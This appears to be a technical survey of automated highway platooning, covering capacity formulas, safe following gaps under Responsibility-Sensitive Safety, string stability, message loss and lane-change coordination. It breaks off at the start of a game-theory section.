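# Platoon formation and lane changing among autonomous highway vehicles: incentives, collision avoidance and the conflict between speed and cooperation

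## Platoons, lane changes and what vehicles trade off

A platoon is a group of vehicles that follow each other closely in one lane under automatic, usually coordinated, control. Engineers have worked on platoons since the 1980s, first to get more cars through existing lanes and later, mostly for trucks, to save fuel. California PATH, a research programme of the University of California and the state's transport department, drove a four-car platoon on Interstate 15 in San Diego in 1994 and an eight-car platoon there in 1997.

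Most of that early work concerned a single line of vehicles that started and stopped together. On an ordinary highway, vehicles enter and exit at different places, so they have to change lanes to join a platoon and again to leave it. Each lane change needs space that another vehicle must leave free, often without getting anything in return.

### How one vehicle follows another

The first vehicle in a platoon is the leader and the rest are followers. The gap is the distance in metres from the rear of one vehicle to the front of the next. The time headway is the time between the fronts of two successive vehicles passing the same point. Five-metre cars driving at 25 m/s (90 km/h) with gaps of 37.5 m have a headway of 1.7 seconds. Shladover, Nowakowski and Lu (2014), in *Using Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control (CACC) to Form High-Performance Vehicle Streams*, point out that many writers say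 "headway" when they mean the time gap, which leaves out the length of the vehicle. In this example the time gap is 1.5 seconds. The difference is only 0.2 seconds for these cars, but at the same speed it is more than 0.6 seconds for a 16-metre truck, which is as long as some of the time gaps under discussion.

Adaptive cruise control (ACC), now close to standard on new cars, uses the vehicle's own sensors to keep a set time headway. Radar or lidar measures the distance to the vehicle ahead and the difference in speed. Neither measures acceleration, so the computer has to estimate it from successive speed readings, which makes it late and noisy. In a line of ACC cars the delays add up, because the third car's sensors can detect what the first has done only through its effect on the second. Shladover and colleagues assume a total delay of 1.5 seconds per car, so the fourth car begins to respond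 4.5 seconds after the first one brakes. At 25 m/s, it travels 112 m in that time.

Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) adds a radio link to ACC. Many times a second, the vehicle ahead broadcasts its speed, position, acceleration and, in many designs, its braking command. A follower can receive that command within about 100 milliseconds, before the vehicle ahead has slowed measurably. The follower can then keep a shorter gap, because the gap no longer has to cover the time needed to detect the braking. In PATH's road study, ordinary drivers could choose time gaps of 1.1 to 2.2 seconds under ACC and 0.6 to 1.1 seconds under CACC. At 25 m/s, these are gaps of 27.5 to 55 m and 15 to 27.5 m. The radio link also helps keep a braking disturbance from growing as it passes back along the line, a property called string stability.

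A tighter design drops the time gap and holds a fixed distance at every speed. The eight cars of 1997 stayed 6.5 m apart, using radio updates 50 times a second from both the car ahead and the leader. If the radio failed, the cars could open some of the gaps to as much as 15 m. Shladover and colleagues use "platoon" only for this fixed-distance kind and call a line of CACC cars a "string". Much of the newer literature uses the terms more loosely. *Incentive-based Platoon Formation* (Heinovski, Ergenç and colleagues, 2024), for example, uses platooning and CACC almost as synonyms.

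CACC controls only speed, so the driver still steers. *Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Guanetti, Kim and Borrelli, 2018) defines a connected automated vehicle (CAV) as one that drives itself and exchanges messages with other vehicles, the road or the cloud. A CAV can therefore also make the lane changes that platooning requires.

### What close following buys

Platooning reduces air drag for vehicles travelling in another's slipstream and, to a lesser extent, for the vehicle in front. Chen and Hall (2026), in *Vehicle Platooning*, put the energy saving for trucks at 4 to 7 percent for the leader and 10 to 15 percent for a follower. Every truck in the platoon therefore has a reason to prefer a place further back.

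The other benefit is road space. For platoons of *n* vehicles, each of length *L*, with gaps *d* inside the platoon and a larger gap *D* to the next platoon, all driving at speed *v* in metres per second, the ideal capacity of one lane in vehicles per hour is

3600 *v n* / (*nL* + (*n* − 1)*d* + *D*)

The denominator is the length of road that one platoon occupies, including the gap between platoons. With *v* = 25 m/s, *n* = 10, *L* = 5 m, *d* = 6 m and *D* = 60 m, the result is about 5,500 vehicles an hour, compared with about 2,100 for single cars with gaps of 37.5 m.

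At these gaps, capacity rises with platoon length *n*, from 2,400 vehicles an hour for pairs of cars to 4,100 for five-car platoons and 6,600 for twenty-car platoons. It cannot exceed 8,200, however long the platoons are. The first few followers each add the most capacity, because they spread the long gap *D* over more vehicles. Shrinking *d* helps less if *D* has to stay large, and safety determines how large *D* must be.

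Godbole and Lygeros (2000), in *Safety and Throughput Analysis of Automated Highway Systems*, use this formula to calculate what they call pipeline capacity, the steady flow through a single lane with no entrances or exits. It ignores lane changes, and they treat it as an upper bound. California PATH's fact sheet on the 1997 demonstration, *Vehicle Platooning and Automated Highways*, uses the same arithmetic for eight-car platoons at 65 mph and gets about 5,700 vehicles an hour. It then subtracts a flat 25 percent for manoeuvring near entries and exits, leaving 4,300.

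Platoons also need enough suitable vehicles. The penetration rate is the share of vehicles on the road that are connected and automated. If equipped vehicles are scattered at random among the others, the chance that one of them follows another equals the penetration rate. At 20 percent, only 4 percent of all vehicles would be equipped and directly behind an equipped vehicle. At 50 percent, 25 percent would be. Cheap radio beacons on manually driven cars would help, because an equipped vehicle can follow any car that has a transmitter. Otherwise equipped vehicles have to find each other by speeding up, slowing down or changing lanes.

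### Joining, merging, splitting and leaving

Four operations change which vehicles are in a platoon. Merging combines two platoons in the same lane into one, and splitting divides one platoon into two within its lane. Joining and leaving usually require a lane change.

*Sketch of an IVHS Systems Architecture* (Varaiya and Shladover, 1991), a design for a fully automated highway, describes how platoons merge and split. To merge, the leader of the rear platoon checks that the combined platoon would not exceed a target size, 20 vehicles in the sketch, and sends a request to the platoon ahead. Once the request is granted, the leader speeds up, closes the gap to about a metre and becomes a follower. If the platoon ahead is already merging or splitting, the request fails and the leader tries again after a fixed wait. In a split, a chosen follower becomes a leader and slows until it is a safe distance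 from the vehicle ahead.

Under their rules, only a "free agent", a vehicle travelling on its own, may change lanes. A car in the middle of a platoon must therefore split twice before it can leave, once from the vehicles ahead and once from those behind. It then negotiates for an empty space with the platoon leaders in the next lane and the lane beyond, since a vehicle there might be heading for the same space. The neighbours hold the space open until the lane change is complete.

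The 1997 demonstration used a shorter version. The departing car signaled the lead car by radio, received permission and dropped back, and the car behind it dropped back too. The departing car then changed lanes, and the cars at the rear sped up to close the gap. After a mile in the other lane, it slowed to match speed with the tail of the platoon, moved back and rejoined as the last car.

Joining at the tail is still the simplest method. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic* (Yin, Kasmi and Farhi, 2026) divides it into three phases. First, the system picks a car and a platoon whose last vehicle is at most 150 m behind that car or 5 m ahead of it. Next, the car adjusts its speed and changes lanes. Finally, CACC closes the gap to about 5 m. The platoon accepts no new vehicle while another is joining or splitting off, and it accepts only vehicles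 whose exits fit its existing exit order, so that members don't have to change places later.

Joining a platoon in the middle requires more of the other vehicles. *An Extendable Maneuver Management Framework with Fault-Tolerant Mechanism (2022)* simulated a car entering between the second and third members of a platoon and a member leaving from the middle, where the car behind has to slow and widen the gap before the lane change can begin. The same simulation included a cut-in, in which a vehicle from outside the platoon moves into the space between two vehicles. The car pulled in just ahead of the leader, and the whole platoon made an emergency stop.

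### Lane changes by choice and by necessity

Researchers routinely distinguish discretionary lane changes, which drivers make for advantage, typically to get past a slower vehicle, from mandatory ones, which they need to make to exit, merge from a ramp or avoid a blocked lane. *Pride and Prejudice (2026)*, a study of how drivers communicate through their movements, classified 24 of 40 lane changes as mandatory and 16 as discretionary, and found that drivers in both groups generally did little to make their intentions clear.

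Platooning involves both discretionary and mandatory lane changes. Moving over to join a platoon is discretionary, because the car could stay in its lane. Leaving a platoon to take an exit is mandatory, and the car must do it before it passes the exit. Vehicles outside the platoon face deadlines too. The ten-car platoon in the capacity example is 104 m long and has no gap wide enough for another car, so a driver coming down a ramp beside it has to speed up, slow down or rely on another vehicle to make room. Highway operators raised this concern about much shorter platoons after watching a European demonstration of mixed trucks and cars.

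### Speed, cooperation and safety

Vehicles trade off speed, cooperation and safety in all of these manoeuvres. Speed means the vehicle's own travel time. Cooperation covers joining a platoon, staying in it, opening a gap for another vehicle and yielding. Safety means avoiding collisions and keeping enough margin that sudden braking or a lost radio message does not cause one.

Speed and cooperation conflict because all members of a platoon must drive at the same speed. *Where to Decide?* (2023) notes that to platoon, vehicles have to depart from the speed they would otherwise choose. This hardly matters for trucks, since most drive at 80 to 90 km/h anyway, but car drivers' preferred speeds vary far more. Godbole and Lygeros recognized early that the best policy for each vehicle, which is to cut its own travel time, may not be best for the highway as a whole.

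Heinovski and colleagues express the choice in money. The cost of a trip is the fuel used times its price, plus the travel time times what an hour is worth to the driver.

Two automated cars drive side by side with 60 km to go. Car A is in the right lane behind a truck doing 80 km/h. Car B is in the left lane, platooning behind a fast car doing 120 km/h. Truck and fast car both have radios, so either can lead. Suppose a car burns 5 litres per 100 km at the lower speed and 7 at the higher, following in a platoon saves a tenth of that, and fuel costs €1.80 a litre. A's options are then:

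| Car A's choice | Time | Fuel | Cost if an hour is worth €15 | Cost if an hour is worth €6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the truck at ACC distance | 45 min | 3.0 l | €16.65 | €9.90 |
| Close up and platoon with the truck | 45 min | 2.7 l | €16.11 | €9.36 |
| Overtake and drive alone at 120 km/h | 30 min | 4.2 l | €15.06 | €10.56 |
| Change lanes and join behind B | 30 min | 3.8 l | €14.30 | €9.80 |

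If an hour is worth €15, A's best option is to join B, and its second best is to overtake alone. If an hour is worth €6, A should stay and close up behind the truck. A's best option changes at just under €8 an hour. B faces the same prices. At €15 an hour it already has the cheapest option, and moving right to platoon with the truck would cost it €1.81 more. At €6 an hour that move would save it 44 cents.

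The table leaves out the lane change and its safety constraints. A has to gain 40 km/h, which takes 5.6 seconds at an acceleration of 2 m/s². If B holds its speed, it closes in by 31 m in that time. A can pull out in front of B only if B is at least 31 m plus a safe following gap behind. Otherwise A waits for B to pass and pulls in behind it, which doesn't slow B. But if a long line of cars follows B, there may be no gap for A for some time, and A needs another car to yield.

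If B drops back 30 m to make room, it loses about 0.9 seconds, worth less than half a cent at €15 an hour, plus a little fuel to regain speed. Every minute A spends stuck behind the truck costs it about 5 cents compared with joining. The two cars therefore gain overall if B makes room, but B itself loses slightly, so a controller that counts only B's own costs will keep the gap closed. If A's controller puts too much weight on speed, A may force its way in anyway, and if it puts too much on platooning, A may stay behind the truck when its passengers would gladly have paid to pass.

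### The kinds of evidence

Researchers study these trade-offs with several methods. Safety calculations show which gaps and lane changes avoid a collision, given assumptions about braking and delay. Researchers use game theory to predict when a vehicle like B would yield voluntarily. Simulations in which vehicles learn by trial and error show which behaviour a given set of rewards produces, including behaviour the designers did not intend. Traffic simulations model whole streams of vehicles and can test allowances like PATH's 25 percent. Tests on tracks and public roads measure real gaps and fuel use, usually with few vehicles and trained drivers. Experiments and surveys measure what people accept, both inside a platoon and beside one. Automated vehicles in regular service meet ordinary traffic, though so far they mostly drive outside platoons.

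## Calculations of when following and lane changing are collision-free

A safety calculation assumes the worst likely case, in which the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can until it stops. The gap is safe if the follower can stop without hitting that vehicle, given its own brakes and the delay before they act. Applying the same calculation to each neighbouring vehicle shows whether a lane change is safe.

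### The safe following gap

A vehicle that brakes steadily at *b* m/s² from a speed of *v* m/s travels *v*²/(2*b*) metres before it stops. A follower also needs some time *T* to detect the braking ahead and build up its own, and in that time it covers another *vT* metres. If the vehicle ahead drives at *w* and brakes at *B*, the follower needs a gap of at least

*vT* + *v*²/(2*b*) − *w*²/(2*B*)

This is the follower's reaction distance plus its braking distance, minus the braking distance of the vehicle ahead.

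Two cars travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) with equal brakes have the same braking distance, so the follower only needs a gap as long as the distance it covers before it starts braking. This is 30 m if the delay is 1 second, which is realistic for a car that relies on its own sensors, and 3 m if radio cuts the delay to 0.1 seconds. If the car ahead can brake at 6 m/s² and the follower only at 5 m/s², the car ahead stops in 75 m and the follower needs 90 m, so the gap has to be 15 m longer whatever the delay. The follower with radio then needs 18 m, of which only 3 m is due to the delay, so unequal brakes can matter more than delay once cars have radio.

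If the leading car can brake at 8 m/s² and the following car at 5 m/s², the extra distance is 34 m, which is more than the reaction distance of the car without radio. If the road is wet and both cars can brake only half as hard, the extra distance doubles to about 68 m.

### The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rule

The best-known published version of this formula comes from Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, named it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They allow for a follower that happens to be accelerating, at up to *a* m/s², when the car ahead starts to brake. The minimum gap becomes

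*vT* + *aT*²/2 + (*v* + *aT*)²/(2*b*) − *w*²/(2*B*)

or zero if this is negative. With *a* = 2 m/s² and brakes of 6 and 5, the gap needed at 30 m/s rises from 18 to 19 m for a delay of 0.1 seconds, and from 45 to 58 m for a delay of 1 second.

Under RSS, a situation becomes dangerous when the gap falls below this minimum. The follower may then accelerate at up to *a* for *T* seconds, after which it must brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. When the danger begins, the gap still equals the minimum, which already allows for the worst that can follow, so the follower cannot hit the car ahead before the danger ends. The same argument applies to every dangerous moment of the trip. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) contains a single-lane version of this proof, checked by a theorem prover, a program that verifies each logical step. A check of this type can also run as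 a safety filter that overrides a learned driving policy.

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that the formula can fail when the follower has the better brakes, because it compares only the places where the two cars stop. Suppose both cars drive at 30 m/s, the car ahead brakes at 5 m/s², and the follower brakes at 8 m/s² after a delay of 1 second. The follower stops in 86 m and the car ahead in 90 m, so the formula gives a minimum gap of zero. But the follower comes 2.5 m closer during the delay, and another 4.2 m closer before it slows to the speed of the car ahead. If the gap is less than 6.7 m, it hits the car ahead while both are moving. The original proof assumes that the follower has the weaker brakes, so the theorem is still correct, but an engineer who applied the formula to all pairs of cars would get some of the gaps wrong. Koopman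 and colleagues add a second formula for this case. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the gap needed in this example is under 0.3 m, so the error matters much less for vehicles with radio.

### Why platoon designers accept very small gaps

By the first formula, a 6 m gap at 30 m/s with a delay of 0.1 seconds is safe behind a car that brakes at 6 m/s² only if the follower can brake at 5.77 m/s² or more. Few pairs of ordinary cars have braking that closely matched. Platoon designers accept such gaps because cars that start very close together collide at low relative speed.

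Suppose both cars drive at 30 m/s. The car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², and the follower brakes at 5 m/s² after 0.2 seconds. The speed at which the follower hits the car ahead depends on the gap at the start:

| Gap at the start | Impact speed | In km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 2.8 m/s | 10 |
| 6 m | 6.1 m/s | 22 |
| 15 m | 9.6 m/s | 34 |
| 25 m | 12.1 m/s | 44 |
| 30 m | 9.9 m/s | 36 |
| 35 m | 6.9 m/s | 25 |
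| 40 m | no contact | 0 |

While both cars are braking, the difference in speed between them grows by 3 m/s every second. At a gap of 1 m the cars touch after about 0.6 seconds, while the difference is still small. At 25 m they touch after nearly 4 seconds, just as the car ahead comes to rest. At longer gaps the car ahead has already stopped and the follower keeps slowing down, until at a gap of about 40 m it stops without hitting the car ahead.

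California PATH's platoon design uses gaps from the two ends of this table, about a metre within a platoon and long ones between platoons, and avoids those in the middle. Alvarez and Horowitz (1997) did the calculations for PATH in *Safe Platooning In Automated Highway Systems*. They count a manoeuvre as safe if no platoon can hit the one ahead at more than a set speed, which is 3 m/s in their plotted examples.

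This notion of safety depends on what happens after the first collision. Alvarez and Horowitz prove that a collision during a merge cannot cause another one further back if the platoon behind keeps a somewhat longer gap. The proof assumes that the vehicles have equal masses, rebound elastically and brake as well after the impact as before. Few of these conditions hold when a loaded truck follows a car. The proof also covers only one lane, so it does not apply if the impact pushes a car sideways.

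Godbole and Lygeros built a separate computer tool to calculate the chain of collisions in a line of vehicles driving closer than the safe minimum. A more recent simulation of emergency braking, *Assessing the safety benefits of CACC+ based coordination* (2024), tested standstill gaps of 2, 4 and 6 m. It compared ordinary CACC with CACC+, in which a follower also receives data from vehicles further ahead. CACC+ made collisions less likely and less numerous, but in some cases the remaining collisions were more severe. Longer gaps improved the safety figures but reduced road capacity.

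### Crossing the dangerous middle range

A vehicle that joins a platoon, splits off or changes lanes has to move between the safe gaps at the two ends of the table. When joining, it may start 60 m behind the platoon and end 1 m behind it, passing through the gaps at which emergency braking ahead would cause the hardest impact. It also drives faster than the platoon while it closes in, which would make an impact even harder.

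Alvarez and Horowitz therefore derive a speed limit for a platoon that is closing on another. If *g* is the gap, *u* the highest impact speed that the designer tolerates, and *c* = (*a* + *b*)*T*, the rear platoon's speed must stay below

√(2*bg* + (*b*/*B*)*w*² + *u*² + *bcT*) − *c*

With no delay and no tolerated impact, this is the safe-gap formula solved for the follower's speed. It holds while the gap is long enough for the platoon ahead to stop before any impact. Closer in, both platoons would still be moving when they touched, and the limit becomes

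*w* − *c* + √(*u*² − (*B* − *b*)(2*g* + *cT*))

In one example, the platoon ahead travels at 25 m/s and both platoons can brake at 5 m/s². The delay is 0.03 seconds, acceleration is at most 2.5 m/s², and impacts of up to 3 m/s are tolerated. The rear platoon may then close in at up to 9.9 m/s when it is 60 m away, 5.3 m/s when it is 30 m away, and 2.8 m/s within the last 15 m.

If the rear platoon has weaker brakes, it may be unable to follow safely at some distances. Suppose the platoon ahead drives at 23 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², while the one behind can brake at only 5 m/s². The expression under the second root becomes negative beyond about 1.5 m, and by the first formula, the rear platoon can safely match the speed of the one ahead only from about 20 m. Between 1.5 and 20 m, a rear platoon that holds its distance would hit the one ahead at more than 3 m/s if that one braked fully.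 A platoon that splits off also has to cross this range, which takes about 6 seconds if it drops back at 3 m/s.

Alvarez and Horowitz conclude that every vehicle must be able to brake harder than the one ahead of it, by a margin that also covers the increase in braking from the front of a line to the back. The front vehicles therefore have to brake less hard than they could. In their example, where all vehicles can brake at 5 m/s², a platoon's leader has to be limited to about 3.5 m/s². This makes merging and splitting collision-free but requires about 30 m between platoons at 25 m/s. The leader would also take longer to stop for an obstacle in the road.

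Early work on the PATH design shows why the manoeuvre needs its own calculation. Engineers had verified the message protocol and the speed controllers separately, but when they simulated the two together, platoons collided at high speed.

### String stability

So far the calculations have covered one emergency stop involving two vehicles. String stability concerns small disturbances in a long line of vehicles. If each follower slows a little more than the car ahead, the tenth car may have to brake hard.

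Suppose that the speed of one vehicle oscillates at frequency ω with amplitude *A*, and the speed of the vehicle behind it oscillates with amplitude *A*′. The line is string stable if the ratio |*G*(ω)| = *A*′/*A* is at most 1 for every frequency and every pair of neighbours. After *n* followers with the same controller, the amplitude has changed by a factor of |*G*(ω)|ⁿ, so even a ratio slightly above 1 leads to large oscillations towards the back of a long line.

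Most ACC and CACC systems aim for a gap of *s* + *hv*, where *s* is the standstill distance, *h* the time gap and *v* the follower's speed. A follower already at this gap stays there if it accelerates at (*w* − *v*)/*h*, where *w* is the speed of the vehicle ahead. If the speed of the vehicle ahead oscillates at angular frequency ω, the ratio of the follower's oscillation amplitude to that of the vehicle ahead is then 1/√(1 + *h*²ω²), which is below 1 for any positive time gap.

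Real vehicles can't do this exactly, because the engine and brakes respond with a lag τ. A follower that measures only the gap and the difference in speed always acts late. When |*G*(ω)| includes the lag, disturbances at some frequency grow along a line of such followers unless *h* is at least 2τ, so a lag of 0.5 seconds requires a time gap of at least 1 second. A follower that also receives the acceleration of the vehicle ahead can command its engine or brakes early enough to cancel its own lag, which restores the harmless ratio above. That is why CACC remains string stable at shorter time gaps than ACC. If the message carrying the acceleration arrives late, there is again a minimum time gap, but it is shorter than without the message.

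Suppose ten cars follow one another with a lag of 0.5 seconds and a time gap of 0.6 seconds, and the first car's speed swings by 1 m/s either way in a 4.8-second cycle. With ACC that corrects gap errors at 20 percent a second, each car's swing is about 15 percent larger than that of the car ahead, and the tenth car's speed swings by 3.7 m/s. With perfect CACC, it swings by 0.12 m/s.

A string-stable platoon can still have unsafe gaps. At 30 m/s the ten CACC cars drive about 18 m apart, and if one brakes at 8 m/s² and the car behind can manage only 5 m/s², the impact speed is more than 10 m/s. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles* (2026) reports simulated emergency stops in which a nominal standstill distance of 2.95 m never shrank by more than 1.8 m. But the simulated vehicles were identical, and the paper warns that differences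 in tyre grip and brakes set the limit in practice.

A difference in speed also breaks the guarantee. Barkai, Kreiss and colleagues (2026), in *Transient-Safe Platooning via Dynamic Headway*, studied a vehicle that merges ahead of a platoon at much lower speed. They had in mind rail pods, which may cruise at three times their merging speed, but the geometry is the same when a slow car pulls out in front of a platoon. If the platoon drives at 30 m/s, the merging car at 20 m/s, and both can brake at 5 m/s², the platoon's first vehicle needs a gap of 50 m plus a small margin to avoid a collision, even if it reacts without delay. A time gap of 0.6 seconds gives it 18 m.

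They add this extra distance to the gap that the first follower aims for. As the speeds converge, the extra distance shrinks to zero and ordinary CACC takes over. They then prove that the remaining vehicles stay safe as long as the first follower stays safe and never rolls backwards. The proof assumes identical vehicles, perfect communication and a platoon that was driving steadily before the merge.

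### Lost messages

When messages stop arriving, the delay *T* in the safe-gap formula grows. Guanetti and colleagues give ten messages a second as a typical minimum for vehicle-to-vehicle radio. At that rate, each lost message adds up to 0.1 seconds to the delay, which adds up to 3 m to the safe gap at 30 m/s, so five lost in a row add up to 15 m.

If the radio link fails completely, the follower has to rely on its own sensors. With equal brakes and a delay of 1 second, it needs a gap of 30 m instead of 3 m. If the car ahead brakes at 6 m/s² before the follower has dropped back, the follower closes the 3 m gap within the delay and hits it at a relative speed of 6 m/s. Dropping back by 27 m at a relative speed of 3 m/s takes 9 seconds, and for most of that time the gap is in the range where unequal brakes do the most harm. The follower should still drop back, because it can't safely stay at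 3 m without radio, but no controller can remove the several seconds of risk that the failure creates.

*A Simulation Framework with Guaranteed Error Bounds for Safety and Fuel-Efficiency Analysis* (2025) simulates ten vehicles that must brake suddenly for a crash while messages are lost and traffic in the next lane prevents them from changing lanes. Each vehicle receives messages only from the one ahead. A run ends when the vehicles collide or stop, and it counts as certainly collision-free only if the smallest gap stays above 1 m.

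### The gaps that a lane change needs

A car that changes lanes has up to four neighbours, one ahead and one behind in each of the two lanes. The car and each neighbour have to satisfy the safe-gap formula, with whichever vehicle is behind as the follower.

For example, a car driving at 25 m/s might change lanes because a truck ahead is driving at 22 m/s. Traffic in the next lane is moving at 30 m/s. All vehicles can brake at 6 m/s² and have a reaction time of 1 second.

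| Pair | Speed of the rear vehicle | Speed of the front vehicle | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing car and the truck ahead of it | 25 m/s | 22 m/s | 37 m |
| Car behind in the old lane and the changing car | 25 m/s | 25 m/s | 25 m |
| Changing car and the car ahead in the new lane | 25 m/s | 30 m/s | 2 m |
| Car behind in the new lane and the changing car | 30 m/s | 25 m/s | 53 m |

The conditions in the old lane apply until the car has left it, and those in the new lane apply once the car starts to enter. The car behind in the old lane matters most when the changing car slows down first, as a platoon member does when it drops back to leave. The gap behind in the new lane is the largest of the four. If the car speeds up to 30 m/s before it moves over, that gap shrinks from 53 to 30 m, but the car has to close in on the truck to do so.

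Under RSS, two vehicles are in danger only if they are too close both along the road and sideways. Two cars can therefore drive side by side in neighbouring lanes, and the car changing lanes may pass close to the truck once it is far enough to one side. This is based on the rule "Do not cut-in recklessly". Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deliberately avoid a stricter rule under which a car could change lanes only if it disturbed no one else. They argue that in most countries a car following that rule would be so cautious that it would block traffic.

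A car needs far less room to enter a platoon if the formula's conditions hold. With radio, equal brakes and equal speeds of 30 m/s, a 5 m car needs 3 m ahead and 3 m behind, or 11 m in all. If each following car may brake at only 5 m/s² while the car ahead brakes at 6 m/s², the entering car needs 18 m on each side, or 41 m in all. To widen a normal 6 m gap to 41 m, the rear half of the platoon has to drop back 35 m, which takes about 18 seconds at a relative speed of 2 m/s.

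*Dynamic Cooperative Vehicle Platoon Control Considering Longitudinal and Lane-changing Dynamics* (Hou, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) describes such an entry step by step. The joining car's place again depends on its exit, and the first car to leave is at the rear. The member behind that place stops following the member ahead of it and slows down to open a gap. The joining car adjusts its speed and starts to change lanes when it has its normal following distance to the car ahead and at least the minimum distance *d*₀ to the car behind. It follows a sine-shaped path, which it keeps recalculating in case the car ahead brakes. The condition on the rear gap is much weaker than the formula above would require of an ordinary car, because the design relies on the rear car to cooperate and keep slowing if necessary.

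*eRSS-RAMP* (2024) extends RSS to the same situation and gives both members duties. The car behind follows the normal RSS response, and the car ahead speeds up, within a limit, to make room. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues avoid asking a car to speed up for one behind it, since that duty can conflict with braking for a car ahead. Their rule asks each car only to slow down for what is in front, so a car can work out its duty towards each neighbour separately and obey the strictest. An extended rule has to specify whether speeding up or braking comes first. *eRSS-RAMP* also departs from RSS by setting the gaps inside the platoon with a time gap plus a measured minimum distance, on the grounds that safety alone can't set the spacing if platoons are to add capacity.

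### Two vehicles heading for the same gap

Checking each pair of cars separately can miss conflicts on roads with three or more lanes. For example, car X in the left lane and car Y in the right lane both want to move into the same 41 m space in the middle lane. Each checks the cars ahead of and behind the space, finds enough room and starts to move. If X and Y are side by side, they collide. If one is ahead of the other, they may not touch, but the space would need to be 64 m long to fit three 18 m gaps and two 5 m cars. Each check was correct for the pair it covered, but X and Y never checked each other because they were two lanes apart and not in each other's paths.

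The sideways part of RSS covers this situation once the cars have started to move. Two cars drifting towards each other are in danger when the gap between them is only just enough for both to stop their sideways motion after the response time. Both must then stop drifting, and afterwards each may only hold its sideways position or move away. Suppose each drifts at 1 m/s, can accelerate sideways at 0.2 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds, and then slows its drift at 0.8 m/s². Each needs about 1.3 m to stop drifting, so the danger begins when their sides are about 2.6 m apart. If both obey, they stop drifting while side by side, each straddling a lane line.

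Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions happen on a multi-lane road if every car always obeys the rule. The proof covers X and Y because it includes every pair of cars, in any lanes. But the rule gives both cars the same duty and doesn't determine which one gets the gap, so both may give up and then both try again. If one car detects sideways motion late, or ignores vehicles two lanes away until they cross a line, the proof no longer holds.

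Two vehicles can avoid moving into the same space by agreeing which will take it before either moves, as in Varaiya and Shladover's negotiation with the platoon leaders of the next two lanes. This works only if every vehicle that might move into the space takes part. A human driver on the far side of the space does not, so an automated car also has to watch for one and be ready to move back.

### Moving a whole platoon

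When a whole platoon has to change lanes, to pass a slow truck or avoid a blocked lane, its vehicles can move together or one after another.

Changing lanes together is simple, but the platoon needs a long gap in the new lane. If the ten-car, 104 m platoon from the capacity example changes lanes at 30 m/s among traffic with the same speed and brakes, and both its leader and the car behind it react after 1 second, it needs 30 m free at each end, or a gap of 164 m. Busy traffic may not have a gap that long. Firoozi, Zhang and Borrelli (2020), in *Formation and Reconfiguration of Tight Multi-Lane Platoons*, give the difficulty of finding one as a main drawback of long single-lane platoons, along with the barrier they form for other drivers who want to cross.

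Changing lanes one after another requires less space at the start but more time. In one version, the last car moves first, as soon as it has a 65 m gap in the new lane. It then holds back the traffic behind it while the space ahead of it grows. If it and the rest of the platoon drive 3 m/s slower than the traffic ahead in the new lane, the space for the other nine cars takes 33 seconds to open. During that time, the platoon occupies both lanes and slows the traffic in them.

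Kong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Emergency Scenarios*, object that both methods fix the order in advance. They argue that a platoon sticking to its pattern can't react well to a fast car coming up from behind, and that a member waiting its turn may hit the obstacle ahead. They want platoons that can split into groups, pass the danger and form up again. This is difficult because there are so many ways to split. In their scheme a platoon can divide between any two neighbours, so three vehicles have 4 possible arrangements and ten have 512. Each arrangement then needs a set of paths on which no two vehicles collide, and ten vehicles make 45 pairs.

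Firoozi and colleagues compute the paths from one platoon formation to another offline, for platoons of three to ten vehicles and a fixed list of formations across one or more lanes. The calculation uses each vehicle's real outline, so it can handle tight spaces, and it treats collision avoidance as a hard constraint. On the road, the leader looks up the manoeuvre and checks it against the planned paths that all surrounding vehicles must broadcast. Firoozi and colleagues state that they do not address uncertainty, so the paths are collision-free if every vehicle drives as planned.

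Kong and colleagues' system instead makes its decisions while the cars are driving. A learned policy chooses how to divide the platoon, a second stage chooses each car's move, and the system discards moves that fail a safety check. In two simulated emergencies with random human traffic, its platoons collided less often than platoons using the methods it was compared with. This result applies to the simulated traffic and does not guarantee that a platoon will avoid collisions.

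### What the proofs assume

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) presents each RSS rule as an assumption about the situation and a guarantee that follows mathematically from it. Whether a vehicle is safe on a real road therefore depends on whether the assumptions hold there, especially those about brakes, delays and neighbouring vehicles.

A follower cannot measure how hard the car ahead could brake, so it has to assume a value for *B*. At 30 m/s, with its own brakes at 5 m/s² and a delay of 0.1 seconds, it needs a gap of 18 m if it assumes 6 m/s² and 93 m if it assumes the car ahead could stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because the values determine both how often the proof applies and how much road each car takes up.

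Koopman and colleagues list many reasons why no fixed value is certain. Better tyres or brakes fitted after purchase can let the car ahead stop faster than expected. Overheated, wet or worn brakes can make the follower stop more slowly. A downhill slope lengthens its stopping distance, and a car that is steering, for example to change lanes, has less grip left for braking. If a designer assumes the worst on all counts, the gaps become so long that nobody would want to use the vehicle. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into many narrow classes, such as a dry flat road or an icy hill, and proving safety within each. The uncertainty is then whether the vehicle has recognised the right class.

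These proofs also assume a fixed maximum delay. The actual delay can exceed it if messages are lost or a sensor fails to detect the braking ahead. RSS deals with the vehicle's decisions, assuming that it perceives its surroundings correctly, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat perception errors as a separate problem.

The last assumption is that every car follows the rules. Even a perfect car in the middle lane of a busy highway can't prevent the cars around it from hitting it, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues promise only that a car which follows the rules will not cause an accident, and collisions are ruled out entirely only if all cars do so. Calculations for joining a platoon also assume that the car behind will slow down to make room. RSS requires a car to restore a safe gap after another has moved in ahead of it, but not to open one beforehand.

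## Game theory: when a self-interested vehicle cooperates

Whether a car slows down to let another into a platoon depends on its controller's objectives. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps predict what the car will do. In its terms, a vehicle cooperates when it chooses what helps the group and defects when it chooses what helps only itself.

### The payoff matrix and three kinds of dilemma

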